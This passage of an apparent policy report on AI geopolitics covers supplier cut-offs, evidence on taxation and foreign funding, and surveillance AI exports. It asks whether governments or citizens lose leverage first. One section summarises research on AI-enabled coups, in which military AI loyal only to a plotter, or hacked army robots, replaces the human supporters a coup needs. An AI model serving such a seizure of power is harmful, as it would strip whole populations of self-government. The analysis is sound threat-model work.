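Companies also had considerable power in this case. Anthropic chose which foreign organizations could use Mythos Preview and which had to wait, and it negotiated with the EU almost as another government would. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal warns that AI companies could also cut off weaker states in a dispute over taxes or regulation, though he gives no example of one doing so. Still, a company with most of its customers in rich countries would lose little by leaving a small market, and a government considering a higher levy on foreign AI would have to take that into account.

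If Anthropic left Kenya, Kenyans could still buy from OpenAI or Google, but a US government order could cut them off from every American supplier at once. A company normally wants more customers, while a government may care more about security or about punishing someone. When these aims conflict, the government wins, as it did in June. A contract with an AI company therefore can't protect a lagging country against the company's government, and an agreement with the government wouldn't stop the company from raising its prices or withdrawing.

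The distinction between companies and the government matters less in China. Segal has little doubt that the Communist Party controls the country's technology companies. China has its own export controls, and Woodward and Rogoyski expect that it could withhold future models, for example if someone used Chinese AI to attack Chinese interests.

### What a cut-off costs the supplier

The price of AI affects how much a cut-off hurts each side. The German manufacturer in the earlier example earned €30 million a year more with frontier AI than with an open-weight model that cost the same to run. If competition has pushed the price of frontier AI down to its running cost, a cut-off costs the manufacturer that €30 million, and the suppliers lose no profit. If a monopolist has been charging €30 million on top of the running cost, the manufacturer loses nothing by switching to the open model, and the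 monopolist loses €30 million. Cheap frontier AI benefits the customer but also gives the supplier's government more leverage over the customer, at less cost to the government's own companies.

The example leaves out security and the cost of switching in a hurry, which could be large. In a joint British and American test, the open-weight model Kimi K3 failed to take full control of the target program in any of 41 attempts, while the best closed models succeeded in about half. A country that had only the open model could have to defend itself against criminals with stolen or fraudulent access to the better ones.

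Woodward and Rogoyski think AI companies' growing foreign revenue discourages cut-offs. Anthropic had just filed for a stock market listing when the order arrived, and investors had recently valued it at $965 billion. But the officials who sign such orders don't bear the companies' losses. They may worry more about damage to the whole industry, which Rozenshtein thought was why the government wanted a quick settlement in June, but they would hardly worry about losing one small country's business.

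American companies also depend on foreign researchers, and the order locked some of them out of models they had helped build. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had already fallen by 89% since 2017. A government that often treats foreign researchers as security risks may lose some of them to its competitors.

Customers who fear a cut-off can look for other suppliers. CEPA, an American think tank that works on transatlantic relations, argues that European and Asian customers are already doing so. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* expects that many would turn to Chinese AI. It is unclear how many have switched, and losing one company's newest models for three weeks may not have been enough to persuade customers to pay for switching. Those who use a model run on a Chinese company's servers also come under another government's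 control.

Open-weight models offer more protection because nobody can switch off a copy that a country has already downloaded. But the US could still make these models harder to get. In July 2026, its government was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. A group representing 179 startup founders and companies urged it to keep them available, as did a coalition that included Microsoft and Nvidia. OpenAI and Anthropic, however, were raising concerns about Chinese models. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep their own copies of the weights and enough computing power to run them.

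Governments can also retaliate by taxing American companies or withholding something the United States needs, such as Dutch lithography machines. The EU had an opportunity in June, when it was about to join Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure supplies of AI chips and critical minerals (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI takes centre stage at G7*). In public, its officials protested and spoke of technological sovereignty, while Macron promised more money for French AI. Retaliation would have been risky because Europe was asking for access to the same models at the time.

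The longer-term risk for the United States is that other countries stop depending on it. Until 2000, it deliberately made GPS less accurate for civilians, and it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe responded by building its own system, Galileo, although most European countries were American allies. Russia revived its system and China built another, and the three systems together cost tens of billions of dollars. Frontier AI is harder to duplicate than GPS because a new model can fall behind within months, while a navigation satellite works for years.

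## Do citizens lose influence when their government is funded from abroad?

An AI power that can cut a country off can also pay its government, as Lee expected the "parent" nations to do. The money might change how that government treats its people. Political scientists have long suspected that a government doesn't need to bargain with its people if it doesn't need to tax them. Weigel (2020), in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, traces the idea to histories of early modern Europe, in which kings needed money for wars and their subjects refused to pay until they got a say in government.

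Foreign funding would reduce citizens' influence only if people who pay taxes demand more from their government and a government that depends on their taxes gives in more often. Researchers can test the first claim with an experiment that taxes some people and not others. To test the second, they have to compare whole countries, and the results are harder to interpret because oil and foreign aid are not randomly assigned.

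### Two experiments with taxes

Kananga is a city of about a million people in the Democratic Republic of Congo. In 2015, the national government split up the country's provinces, and the one governed from Kananga lost a diamond-rich territory. The province's finance minister put the loss at 40% of revenue. The governor then turned to a property tax that hardly anyone had ever paid.

The provincial government agreed to introduce the tax in a random order, which let Weigel measure its effects. In 2016, tax collectors went door to door in 253 of the city's 431 neighborhoods. They wrote a taxpayer number on each house and asked the owner for the year's tax. Most owners owed about $2, or about a day's income for a typical household. In the other 178 neighborhoods, owners were still supposed to go to the tax office on their own. There, 0.1% of owners paid, compared with 11.6% in the neighborhoods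 the collectors visited.

Weigel then counted the people who attended town hall meetings with officials or left an anonymous evaluation of the government in a drop box downtown. Participating cost them about a day's household income on average, in fares and lost time. The tax campaign still raised the share of people who did at least one by 5 percentage points, from 16%.

People who had paid the tax were no more likely to take part than neighbors who hadn't. Those who tended to take part had received a taxpayer number but not yet paid. Weigel thinks bargaining explains this best, since people can threaten to withhold a tax only once someone tries to collect it. At the meetings, many residents asked for better roads or a more open government in return for future payment. But some people took part after they had paid, when they had nothing left to withhold. The collectors' visits also convinced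 people that the government was more capable than they had thought, which may have made it seem more worth talking to.

The experiment doesn't show that the government gave residents what they asked for. Congo's authorities canceled elections in 2016 and 2017, so residents couldn't vote out an official who ignored them. The effect did not appear to fade in the 4 to 13 months after the collectors' visits, but ICTD points out that a first tax campaign can't show what happens once people are used to paying.

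*Keeping the Public Purse* (Paler 2013) directly compared taxes with windfalls, money a government receives without taxing its people. The study had 1,863 participants from 93 villages in Blora, a poor farming district in Indonesia that got most of its budget from the central government and expected a lot of oil and gas money. Paler's dissertation, *How Revenue and Information Shape Citizen Political Behavior* (2012), describes an earlier version of the study in detail.

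Participants in the windfall group earned 10,000 rupiah, about $1, for taking part. Those in the tax group earned 14,000, but the canvasser took back 4,000 as a pretend tax, so both groups ended up with the same amount. The canvasser then used 10,000 rupiah to represent the district's income per person. The windfall group saw 8,000 of it come from the central government and natural resources, while the tax group saw their own 4,000 go into the budget along with 6,000 from elsewhere.

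The tax group was more interested in watching how the district used its budget. Everyone also received a postcard for telling the district's leaders whether they were doing a good or a bad job. The tax group was no more likely to return the postcard, but the share of people who used it to criticize the government was 6 percentage points higher in that group.

| Place | What people did | No tax or windfall | Tax | Source |
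|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kananga | Attended a town hall or submitted an evaluation | 16% | about 21% | Weigel |
| Kananga | Did both | 3.5% | about 6% | Weigel |
| Blora | Wanted to learn more about the district budget | 76% | 81% | Paler |
| Blora | Returned the postcard | 79% | 78% | Paler |

FORRT's *Keeping the Public Purse*, an entry in a catalogue of replication attempts, records that other researchers reran Paler's data and code and reproduced seven of eight claims, but did not repeat the experiment with new people. The treatment was also mild, because participants lost money they had held for only a few minutes. Across all groups, 93% of participants lived in households that had paid some real tax in the past year.

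Taxes made people somewhat more demanding in both places, by about five percentage points on most of the measures that changed. That effect is modest for a theory meant to explain the rise of parliaments, though a real tax paid for decades could have a larger effect than one visit from a collector.

A lagging country that lost its payroll taxes to AI would also be moving in the opposite direction from Kananga, where tax collection increased. Neither experiment removed a tax that people were used to paying. Portuguese voters who stopped paying income tax because they had lost their jobs would still have a parliament, parties and newspapers, and they might be angrier than before.

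Kananga's governor turned to citizens for money because he had lost his diamond revenue. A government that loses tax revenue to foreign AI and gets nothing in return may similarly start taxing people it did not tax before. Its people would be poorer, but they might have more say in government than if a foreign power had covered the shortfall.

Paler also tested whether people care less about waste when the money didn't come from them. Half of each group learned that only about 30% of the district's budget went to programs and services for citizens, much less than most had believed. This raised by 44 percentage points the share who thought the government was doing worse than expected, with about the same effect in the tax and windfall groups. If that holds elsewhere, a government that had to publish what foreign AI companies paid it, and how it spent the money, would face some of the same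 pressure as one funded by taxes.

### How foreign money could keep a ruler in power

In *The Perils of Unearned Foreign Income*, Ahmed (2012) studied 97 countries between 1975 and 2004. He found that in the more autocratic ones, foreign aid and remittances were associated with fewer changes of government, fewer regime collapses and less major political unrest. He argues that both kinds of income help a ruler pay for patronage, meaning jobs and favors for supporters.

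Remittances can help a ruler even though they go to families and not to the government. A family that can pay for a private clinic has less need of public care, so the government can spend the public clinic's budget on its supporters. Devpolicy's *Remittances and aid in small states* (2026) cites research by Abdih and colleagues, who link large remittances to weaker governance. They argue that the money shields households from the government's failures, so households put less pressure on it to reform. If so, paying AI income directly to households would not fully solve the problem, although it would clearly make them better off.

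Foreign governments usually want something in return for their aid. *A Political Economy of Aid* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2009) models aid as a payment for policy concessions. In the model, a leader needs the support of a certain number of people to stay in office. A concession to a foreign power hurts the country's people, including those supporters, so the leader has to compensate the supporters.

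Suppose a foreign power wants a concession that would cost each of a country's 10 million people $10, or $100 million in total, and it offers the government $20 million. A dictator who relies on 10,000 supporters can compensate them with $100,000 and keep the rest. An elected leader who relies on 5 million voters would need $50 million to compensate them, so she turns the offer down. The dictator and the foreign power both gain from their deal, while nearly everyone else in the dictator's country loses $10.

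The pattern of aid from rich countries between 1960 and 2001 fits this model reasonably well. Poor countries whose leaders depended on few people were the most likely to receive aid. Among recipients, those whose leaders needed more supporters got more, as one would expect if their concessions cost more. The conclusion that aid left ordinary people worse off comes from the model, not from these data.

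The model fits Lee's bargain between an AI power and a dependent country better than the taxation experiments do. It predicts that an autocrat would accept a smaller subsidy than a democratic leader would in exchange for letting foreign AI companies operate freely. But Lee's subsidies are meant to support most of the population. An AI power that cared about stability might insist that they reach everyone, which would leave the autocrat less to spend on patronage.

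### Oil before and after the 1970s

Oil is the best-studied source of money that governments don't have to raise from their people. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, concludes that there is robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian regimes last longer. Others have argued that this evidence is misleading, because a dictatorship that scares off every other industry will look dependent on oil even if oil played no part in making it a dictatorship. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore tracked individual countries over time, using data going back to 1800. They found no sign that countries became less democratic, or democratized more slowly, as their oil income grew.

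*The Big Oil Change*, by Andersen and Ross, reexamines Haber and Menaldo's data and models. It concludes that Haber and Menaldo may be right about the period before the 1970s, but that oil has clearly held back democracy since about 1980. Andersen and Ross think this is because foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in developing countries until the governments of those countries captured it during the 1970s. Ross helped build the case that Haber and Menaldo attacked, so he isn't a neutral judge, but the explanation makes sense because a ruler can't buy support with money that goes to foreign shareholders.

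For most lagging countries, AI now resembles oil before the 1970s, because foreign companies keep the income. Andersen and Ross's finding suggests that this alone wouldn't make a government less dependent on its citizens. The risk would come later, if the government collected a large share of that income and so faced some of the same temptations as an oil state. Digital services taxes are nowhere near collecting that much.

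The comparison is also limited because foreign oil companies took a country's oil profits but not most of its people's jobs. If foreign AI took both profits and jobs, citizens would have less to bargain with, even though their government would have no new income to make it less dependent on them.

### Aid depends on what the donor wants

There is more reason to doubt an aid curse than an oil curse. Altincekic and Bearce (2014), in *Why There Should Be No Political Foreign Aid Curse*, argue that aid is poorly suited to keeping a ruler in power. It is much less useful than oil revenue for bribing rivals or expanding the police, because donors attach conditions to it, they often pay for particular projects instead of giving cash, and the amounts are unreliable from year to year.

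Bermeo (2016), in *Aid is Not Oil*, studied whether foreign aid affects democratization, using data on 129 developing countries between 1973 and 2010. During the Cold War, countries that got more aid were less likely to become more democratic. After the Cold War, she found no such pattern on average. She attributes the change to donors, who choose what kind of aid to give. Cash is the cheapest way to buy a favor from a dictator because he can spend it as he likes, but it also helps him stay in power. During the Cold War, donors often accepted that. They gave Mobutu, the dictator of Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of Congo), hundreds of millions of dollars a year for his help against communists in Angola. Afterward, donors needed fewer such favors and cared more about democracy.

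The exceptions support her explanation. In each year, Bermeo singled out the five countries that received the most American military aid, as a rough measure of which ones mattered most to the United States. In those countries, more economic aid still went together with less democratic change even after the Cold War. Oil income didn't follow this pattern. It was associated with less democratic change after the Cold War as well, and strategic importance made no clear difference. (When she compared each country with itself, the result for oil was significant in only one of four models, which gives Haber and Menaldo some support. Bermeo suspects that rulers with oil save in good years, so yearly changes in income have little effect.)

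She also checked three earlier studies that had found a political curse from aid, using their authors' own data:

| Earlier study | What it concluded | What Bermeo found in its data |
|---|---|---|
| Morrison (2009) | Grants, like other revenue that doesn't come from taxes, make political change less likely | The result for grants holds before 1989 but not after 1991 |
| Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2010) | Aid, like oil, helps autocrats survive | The result for aid alone is indistinguishable from zero |
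| Ahmed (2012) | Aid and remittances both reduce changes of government in autocracies | In the only model that separates the two, neither has a significant effect |

Ahmed's finding is therefore weaker evidence about aid by itself than it first appears. Still, a statistically insignificant result doesn't prove that aid has no effect, especially in a model that has to separate the effects of two kinds of income.

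AI could bring back the conditions in which aid was associated with less democracy. Bermeo's data end in 2010, before the United States and China were competing over AI. If both want military bases, minerals, data-center sites or votes at the United Nations, they may again care more about a government's loyalty than about how it treats its people. A country with nothing either power wanted would face less of this risk, but it would probably also get less money.

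An AI power might also provide services, such as free tutoring software. Like a donor's vaccination program, the software can't be handed to the police, but Bermeo points out that a gift frees up money if the government would have bought the same thing anyway. A government that no longer has to pay teachers can spend their salaries on something else, including soldiers. This would matter more with AI than with most aid, because AI could replace much more of the work governments now pay people to do.

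### Egypt and its creditors

Citizens can also lose influence while still paying taxes, if their government owes the money to foreigners. In the 1870s, Egypt formally belonged to the Ottoman Empire but largely governed itself. By 1876, its ruler, Ismail, had borrowed around £90 million, mostly from European investors, and could no longer keep up the payments. That year, he had to accept a European debt commission, which received the taxes set aside for the creditors, and two controllers, one British and one French, who supervised the government's income and spending. In 1878, a British official became finance minister. Ismail dismissed his European ministers in 1879, and Britain and France got the Ottoman sultan to depose him. A law of 1880 committed about half of Egypt's revenue to the debt.

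The revolt came after the creditors had taken control. In September 1881, an army colonel, Ahmed Urabi, led his troops to the palace and demanded a parliament and a larger army. The assembly that met that winter asked to vote on the half of the budget that didn't go to the creditors. The controllers opposed even this. In 1882, Britain bombarded Alexandria, defeated Urabi's army and began an occupation that lasted for decades.

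Heavily taxed Egyptians demanded a say in how the government spent their money, much as the theory of taxation predicts. They gained little, because the officials in charge of the budget answered to bondholders backed by a foreign navy. So a government's dependence on taxes protects citizens only if the government is free to make concessions in return.

The parallel with AI is loose, because a company that sells AI to a government is not its creditor and doesn't run its treasury. The parallel is closer if a country borrows abroad to replace lost tax revenue, or promises future revenue or minerals in return for AI. The creditor could then insist that the government pay it before funding schools or pensions, and an AI power that wanted to enforce the deal could threaten to withdraw the country's AI instead of sending a fleet.

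Egypt's creditors also depended on the peasants who grew the cotton and paid the taxes that serviced the debt. The creditors would have lost money if too many peasants had starved or stopped working. A lender repaid in minerals dug by robots would not face that risk.

### Why United Fruit built hospitals

The United Fruit Company, an American banana grower, had a large land concession in Costa Rica from 1899 to 1984. Mendez and Van Patten (2022), in *Multinationals, Monopsony, and Local Development*, found that the company left the area better off, even though it was powerful and far richer than its workers. They used census data to compare households just inside the edge of the company's land with households just outside it, where the land was much the same. Those on the company's side had higher living standards, and the difference was still visible long after the company had left.

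The company spent heavily on housing, schools and hospitals because managers had trouble attracting and keeping workers, according to its records. It invested more in places where workers had better alternatives. The company acted out of self-interest, mostly offering these services in place of higher wages. In an economic model that Mendez and Van Patten fitted to the data, the company raised Costa Rica's overall welfare by 2.9%, but would have lowered it by about 6% if workers had been half as able to move elsewhere.

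United Fruit had to win over workers because bananas grow in particular places and people had to pick them. A developer in California can sell AI in Costa Rica without hiring anyone or using any land there. If it did build a data center there, it would need a few technicians, plus a site and electricity, which it would get from landowners, power companies and the government. Most people living nearby would therefore have nothing the developer needed that they could withhold.

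Costa Ricans could still matter to the company as customers. A business that can switch to another supplier or to an open-weight model has something like the banana worker's ability to leave, so the company has to offer it a better deal. But a household has this power only while it has money to spend. If the government buys AI for everyone with money from abroad, the government can switch suppliers and households can't, so the company has to please officials, whatever users think of the service.

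## Who loses leverage first, governments or their citizens?

Several factors could decide whether a government or its citizens lose leverage first as foreign AI takes over a country's work. One is whether the AI supplier has to please officials or households.

In a democracy with few natural resources, the government would probably lose leverage first. It could become unable to tax, regulate or refuse its AI suppliers while it still needed its citizens' work, taxes and votes. In an autocracy that foreigners pay for minerals or military bases, citizens would probably lose leverage first, because the ruler could replace their taxes with foreign money and some of his officials, police and soldiers with foreign AI. In a country that depends on exporting services, jobs could disappear first, and then both the government and its citizens would lose leverage.

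The order matters because the side that still has leverage may be able to protect the other. Voters who control their government can make it share its budget fairly even when that budget is shrinking. A ruler who doesn't need his people can keep the money for himself, even if there is more of it each year. The order also affects what outsiders can do, because strengthening a government against foreign AI companies helps its citizens only if the government still answers to them.

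### When the government loses first

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) warns that reliance on American or Chinese AI could weaken a country's practical control over the systems it depends on, even if its formal sovereignty remains intact. Suppose Portugal's parliament passes a law that lets patients sue AI companies for wrong diagnoses, and the company that supplies most Portuguese hospitals announces that it will leave. The hospitals ask for an exemption and get one. Parliament still has the legal power to remove the exemption, but doing so could leave most hospitals without their AI supplier.

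Companies sometimes leave a country over regulation. *AI's Political Impact*, a chapter of the World Bank's 2026 World Development Report, gives the example of Deliveroo, which pulled out of Spain after a 2021 law made delivery platforms treat couriers as employees. Spaniards could still order food from other companies, but a hospital that had built its records and schedules around one AI system would have more trouble replacing it. The chapter argues that high switching costs make a supplier's exit credible even if the supplier never threatens to leave. Regulators may also have to rely on the companies to explain what their technology can do.

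Governments can influence each other just as quietly. The Cartagena Protocol is a treaty on genetically modified organisms, which the European Union wanted to regulate more strictly than the United States did. States with closer ties to the EU were more likely to ratify it early, while those closer to the United States were slower to support it or never did. The World Bank's chapter uses this case to argue that a dependent country may adjust its technology policy even if no one threatens it. But some of these countries may simply have agreed with their larger partner, and outsiders can't easily distinguish agreement from pressure.

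Other pressure is explicit. In August 2026, Reuters reported on a draft letter from the US State Department to 35 governments that had signed an American statement on AI, but couldn't establish whether the department would send it. According to Brookings, the draft says that a country can't combine membership in Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain alliance, with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. Kazakhstan had joined both Pax Silica and a new Chinese-led AI organization. It would be legally free to ignore the letter, but it would have to consider what it might lose by doing so.

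Citizens would keep most of their leverage at home in this situation. A government that has lost tax revenue to foreign AI and received nothing in return would need its remaining taxpayers more than before. But citizens' votes would have less effect on policy. In July 2015, 61% of Greek voters rejected the terms of a bailout from Greece's creditors. Their government accepted similar terms about a week later, with the banks running out of cash. Greeks could still vote their government out, but any government they elected would have struggled to do what they wanted.

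A government is more likely to lose leverage before its citizens do if it depends on a foreign AI power for defense, because it then has more to fear from a dispute. Direct sales of foreign AI services to firms and households also weaken the government, because it receives little of the money and, in a dispute, its voters may side with the supplier to keep the service.

A government has more leverage over foreign companies when they want access to a large market. Brookings acknowledges that American technology companies have changed their behavior to keep access to Europe, so Portugal has more influence inside the EU than it would have alone. A government also gains leverage when a company invests on its territory. Before a company builds a data center, it can threaten to go elsewhere. Once the data center is built, the company can't move it, and the government can demand higher taxes. Economists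 call this shift the "obsolescing bargain", but it gives a country no leverage over a company that serves it from abroad.

### When citizens lose first

A ruler needs money and people who carry out his orders. Foreign money could replace his people's taxes, although the evidence that this keeps rulers in power is stronger for oil revenue than for foreign aid. He could also use foreign AI to replace some of the soldiers and officials who carry out his orders. A dictator may lose power if soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd, or if clerks warn the dissidents they are supposed to watch. The more of this work AI does, the fewer people are in a position to refuse.

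So far, governments have mostly imported AI for surveillance. Semafor's *Africa's rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026) describes research from Britain's Institute of Development Studies, which found that 11 African countries had spent more than $2 billion on facial recognition and car tracking, including over $470 million by Nigeria. Chinese companies supplied all 11, according to the South China Morning Post, and governments often used systems sold for public safety against opposition politicians and peaceful protesters. Earlier research by the institute found that Chinese banks offered African governments large loans to buy such systems from Chinese companies. These loans let a government buy surveillance systems before it has raised the money from the citizens it will watch, though someone has to repay the debt.

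DW's *Huawei, Africa and the global reach of surveillance tech* (2019) describes the best-known case, which the *Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2019. Technicians from the Chinese company Huawei had reportedly helped two African governments spy on their opponents. In Uganda, they reportedly helped the authorities break into the WhatsApp and Skype accounts of Bobi Wine, a popular musician and opposition politician. In Zambia, they reportedly helped the government access the communications of bloggers who ran a pro-opposition news site, and police then tracked and arrested the bloggers.

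Huawei and both governments denied the reports. However, The China Project's *Huawei helps African governments spy on opponents* (2019) points out that Zambia's ruling party had itself announced on Facebook that police working with Huawei experts had tracked down four bloggers. The *Journal* found no evidence of spying on behalf of Beijing. If its report is right, Huawei's technicians gave the two governments skills they lacked, strengthening them against their citizens without obviously making them obey China.

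It didn't make them safe, either. Zambia's ruling party lost the 2021 election. Uganda's president, Yoweri Museveni, won his election that year, but his security agencies still use much older methods. *Uganda's Dark Days Return* (allAfrica, 2026) describes them abducting and torturing political opponents, which they can't do without people willing to carry out the orders.

Broader evidence comes from *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), which covers 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. It compares these deals with trade in other advanced technologies, such as robotics, to account for some countries trading more than others. By this comparison, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, while American exports showed no such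 bias.

Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years with more political unrest, and the quality of their elections tended to fall at the same time. Beraja and colleagues found no such decline in mature democracies that bought it. The purchases may be a symptom of the decline rather than its cause, since a ruler who is tightening control might both buy surveillance AI and harass the opposition. Mature democracies made more deals overall, at 18 per country against 8.5 for the others, and they are generally richer. How a government uses surveillance AI seems to depend on who can stop it from abusing the technology.

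Countries other than China supply such technology too. The Institute of Development Studies names Germany, Italy and Israel as the major exporters of phone-hacking software to Africa, while American and British companies dominate social media surveillance there. In *The Impact of Chinese Tech Provision on Civil Liberties in Africa*, Gagliardone (2020) traces some fears about Chinese technology to real abuses and others to assumptions he disputes.

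A government may not fully control the surveillance it imports. In 2021, Uganda signed a $257 million deal with Joint Stock Global Security for traceable digital number plates (Kimathi, *Ministers Katumba, Otafiire applaud Police CCTVs in crime fight*, 2026). In October 2026, a minister told parliament that key security agencies had not taken part in the negotiations and that the system might not work with the police's existing cameras (allAfrica, *Uganda*, 2026). Kisakye (2026) objects in *Uganda is tracking its vehicles* that no law specifies who may look at the data. Ugandans have clearly lost some privacy, but it is less clear how much control their government has gained.

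### Could AI-enabled coups come to lagging countries first?

AI could also help someone who isn't yet in power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), considers how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a country. Today a plotter needs supporters in the army. Coups have succeeded with just a few battalions, but even one battalion has hundreds of people who might refuse to take part or reveal the plot. Military AI loyal only to the plotter would remove this obstacle. The plotter might also hack into robots the army already had. Davidson and colleagues think such a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

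AI-assisted coups may happen in lagging countries before they happen in the United States or China, partly because many poor countries have weaker courts and parliaments. The rules that restrain an AI company also come mainly from its home country, so an American company could obey every American law while someone used its model to overthrow a government abroad. When Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance, it was insisting on protection for Americans. If a coup succeeded in a weakly protected country, plotters might then use the same methods against better protected ones, including the AI powers.

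Outsiders may also want to help a plotter in order to gain minerals, a military base or a friendly vote at the United Nations. When Guatemala's government began to take over the United Fruit Company's unused land, the company lobbied Washington against it. The CIA helped overthrow that government in 1954.

But AI can replace soldiers only where there are robots or drones for it to run, and the AI powers and their richer allies will probably have these in large numbers first. A plotter in a poor country could import AI help with planning, propaganda and hacking sooner, but he would still need armed men. Coups also happen in poor countries without AI, so another one would support the argument only if AI had done something that people would otherwise have had to agree to do.

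A coup plotter who relied on a foreign company's AI would depend on that company and its government. They could switch the model off, as Anthropic's customers learned in June 2026, and he would have fewer loyal officers to replace it. His citizens would lose leverage over him first, and he would then lose leverage over his supplier. He could avoid depending on a supplier by running an open-weight model on his own computers, if it were good enough.

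### When jobs go first

Well over a million people in the Philippines work in call centers and other outsourced services. If their foreign clients switched to AI, these workers could no longer gain anything by striking, and their government would lose tax revenue and foreign currency. Both citizens and government would have less bargaining power.

Some workers in such industries already have little leverage. *AI's Political Impact* cites a 2023 investigation that found some Kenyans labeling data for AI training earned between $1.32 and $2 an hour, when the minimum wage was about $1.20. The chapter attributes poor conditions partly to how cheaply AI companies can move the work to another country. Better AI would let these companies stop hiring people for this work in any country.

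What happens next depends on how the government replaces the lost money. It could tax people it didn't tax before, who might demand something in return. Kenya's protesters, for instance, got the 2024 tax bill withdrawn. If the government takes a subsidy from an AI power instead, its citizens are likely to lose influence next, especially where elections are weak. If it borrows abroad, its creditors may gain a say over the budget, as they did in Egypt.

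Many displaced programmers and call center workers would be young, educated people in large cities, who are well placed to organize protests. In a democracy they could still vote. They may therefore keep their political leverage for a period after losing their jobs. If people used that leverage to win a legal right to a share of mineral revenue, for example, that right might outlast their economic importance.

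*Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* lists weak state institutions, labor-intensive exports and recurring armed conflict among the conditions that make countries vulnerable. Some countries have all three. If one of them lost its export jobs, its government might no longer be able to pay its army, and a general could then use foreign AI to take power.

### What decides the order

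No single condition in the table determines whether a government or its citizens lose leverage first, and the conditions can conflict. In a democracy with oil, for instance, either could lose it first.

| Condition | Government loses first | Citizens lose first | Jobs go first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regime | Democracy with competitive elections | Autocracy or weak democracy | Either |
| Exported services | A small part of the economy | A small part of the economy | A main source of jobs and foreign currency |
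| Natural resources | Few | Minerals or oil that bring the state money | Too few to replace the lost income |
| Military ties | An AI power defends the country | An AI power equips the ruler's own forces | Matter mainly afterward, if they bring in foreign money |
| Whom the AI supplier deals with | Local firms and households | The state | The country's former clients abroad |

Military ties appear in two columns because they can have opposite effects on a government. If an AI power protects Portugal from invasion, the Portuguese government has to be careful not to offend it. An AI power that trains and arms a dictator's police also protects him from his own people.

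### Portugal and a copper-exporting autocracy

The example below compares Portugal with an imaginary poor autocracy that exports copper. The budgets are invented, and 100 represents each government's current revenue.

| | Portugal today | Portugal with foreign AI | Autocracy today | Autocracy with foreign AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes on residents | 95 | 75 | 60 | 45 |
| Copper, aid and other foreign money | 5 | 5 | 40 | 75 |
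| Total | 100 | 80 | 100 | 120 |
| Residents' share | 95% | 94% | 60% | 38% |

Portugal's government has lost a fifth of its revenue but depends on its residents almost as much as before. They can vote it out if it cuts pensions. But the next government will have the same reduced revenue and the same AI suppliers, so voters are mostly choosing who bears the cuts. Portuguese voters would lose leverage only later, if AI took over most of the remaining work or if the state came to rely mainly on foreign money.

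The autocrat is better off. His residents pay him 15 less, but an AI power pays him 35 more for copper and a military base. It also supplies cameras, drones and software that assesses taxes, so he can dismiss officials and police officers he doesn't trust. A general strike that once threatened 60% of his revenue now threatens 38%.

The foreign payment matters more here than the lost jobs. If foreign money had stayed at 40, residents would still provide 53% of the budget and the autocrat would have 15% less to spend, so he would have a reason to keep residents working and paying.

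*AI's Political Impact* cautions that minerals rarely give a developing country much bargaining power unless it can also process them. An autocrat who sells copper to a foreign AI power may therefore get a poor price for his country, but the money can still be plenty for him and his supporters. If his police depend on that power's AI, he will find it hard to refuse when it later asks for terms that favor it more. After years of ignoring his people, he can't easily rally them against it either.

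### Could citizens keep their leverage?

People can have power even when their work isn't needed. Trammell and Patel argue that real power may come from being necessary for production or from being able to destroy things, and that the ability to destroy could remain widespread after full automation. They hope societies can preserve enough of this power for ordinary people to demand a say, but not enough to "bring the world to its knees". They compare this to going to the gym, which replaced some of the exercise people used to get at work.

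This is more encouraging for Portugal, which already has elections and courts that turn a threat of unrest into negotiation. In the copper autocracy, people could block the railway to the mine, but drones could guard a mine and a railway more easily than a whole economy. Trammell and Patel accept that a robotic army could make revolts much easier to suppress. Neither country's citizens can disrupt a data center in California, so disruption gives them leverage mainly over their own government.

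A foreign patron might restrain the autocrat. It may want a stable supply of copper and decide that a hungry population threatens that supply, or its voters may object to supporting a dictator. Some donors cared more about democracy after the Cold War. But a patron that wants stability may prefer a strong dictator to an unpredictable election. Even if it insists on elections, the citizens' protection depends on a foreign government they can't vote for, which may change its mind.

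Cheap AI could also help citizens watch their government. Transparency International's Ukrainian branch runs DOZORRO, a project that uses machine learning to find suspicious public contracts. According to *AI's Political Impact*, DOZORRO has reviewed thousands of risky tenders since 2017 and helped save billions of dollars. But it depends on the government publishing its tenders and on authorities acting on complaints. In the copper autocracy, journalists could use an open-weight model to search leaked contracts, but the police could also use it to look for whoever leaked them.

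According to the World Bank's chapter, AI is likely to strengthen accountability where the rule of law is strong and authoritarian tendencies where institutions are weak. If so, cheap AI would help Portuguese citizens keep their leverage and might make citizens of the autocracy lose theirs faster.

### Signs that would tell the sequences apart

Researchers could follow several measures in the same country over time. Each has an innocent explanation that they would need to rule out.

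| Sign | What it would suggest | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The government drops a popular rule after an AI supplier objects | The government is losing leverage | The rule was badly designed |
| Residents' share of state revenue falls while total revenue rises | Citizens are losing leverage | Copper or oil prices are high |
| The state cuts police and civil service jobs while buying more surveillance AI, and holds fewer fair elections | Citizens are losing leverage | The jobs were unnecessary and the elections got worse for other reasons |
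| Service exports fall before tax revenue does and before the government makes concessions abroad | Jobs are going first | Client countries are in a recession |
| The security forces can't operate without a foreign supplier's staff or servers | A government that has escaped its citizens' control is losing leverage abroad | The supplier is only training local staff |

Some early signs already exist, but they are ambiguous. Canada dropped its digital services tax under American pressure, though the threat concerned trade talks, not access to AI. African governments have bought many surveillance cameras, but they still need police to make arrests. India's large IT companies are hiring slowly but still adding staff.

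A loss of leverage would be hardest to observe when nobody proposes a law because everyone expects the supplier or its government to object. Researchers could look for these missing laws by comparing countries whose voters want similar rules but which depend on foreign AI to different degrees. If the more dependent countries consistently regulated less, their governments would probably have lost leverage, even if no company or foreign official had threatened them.

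## What does building sovereign AI change?

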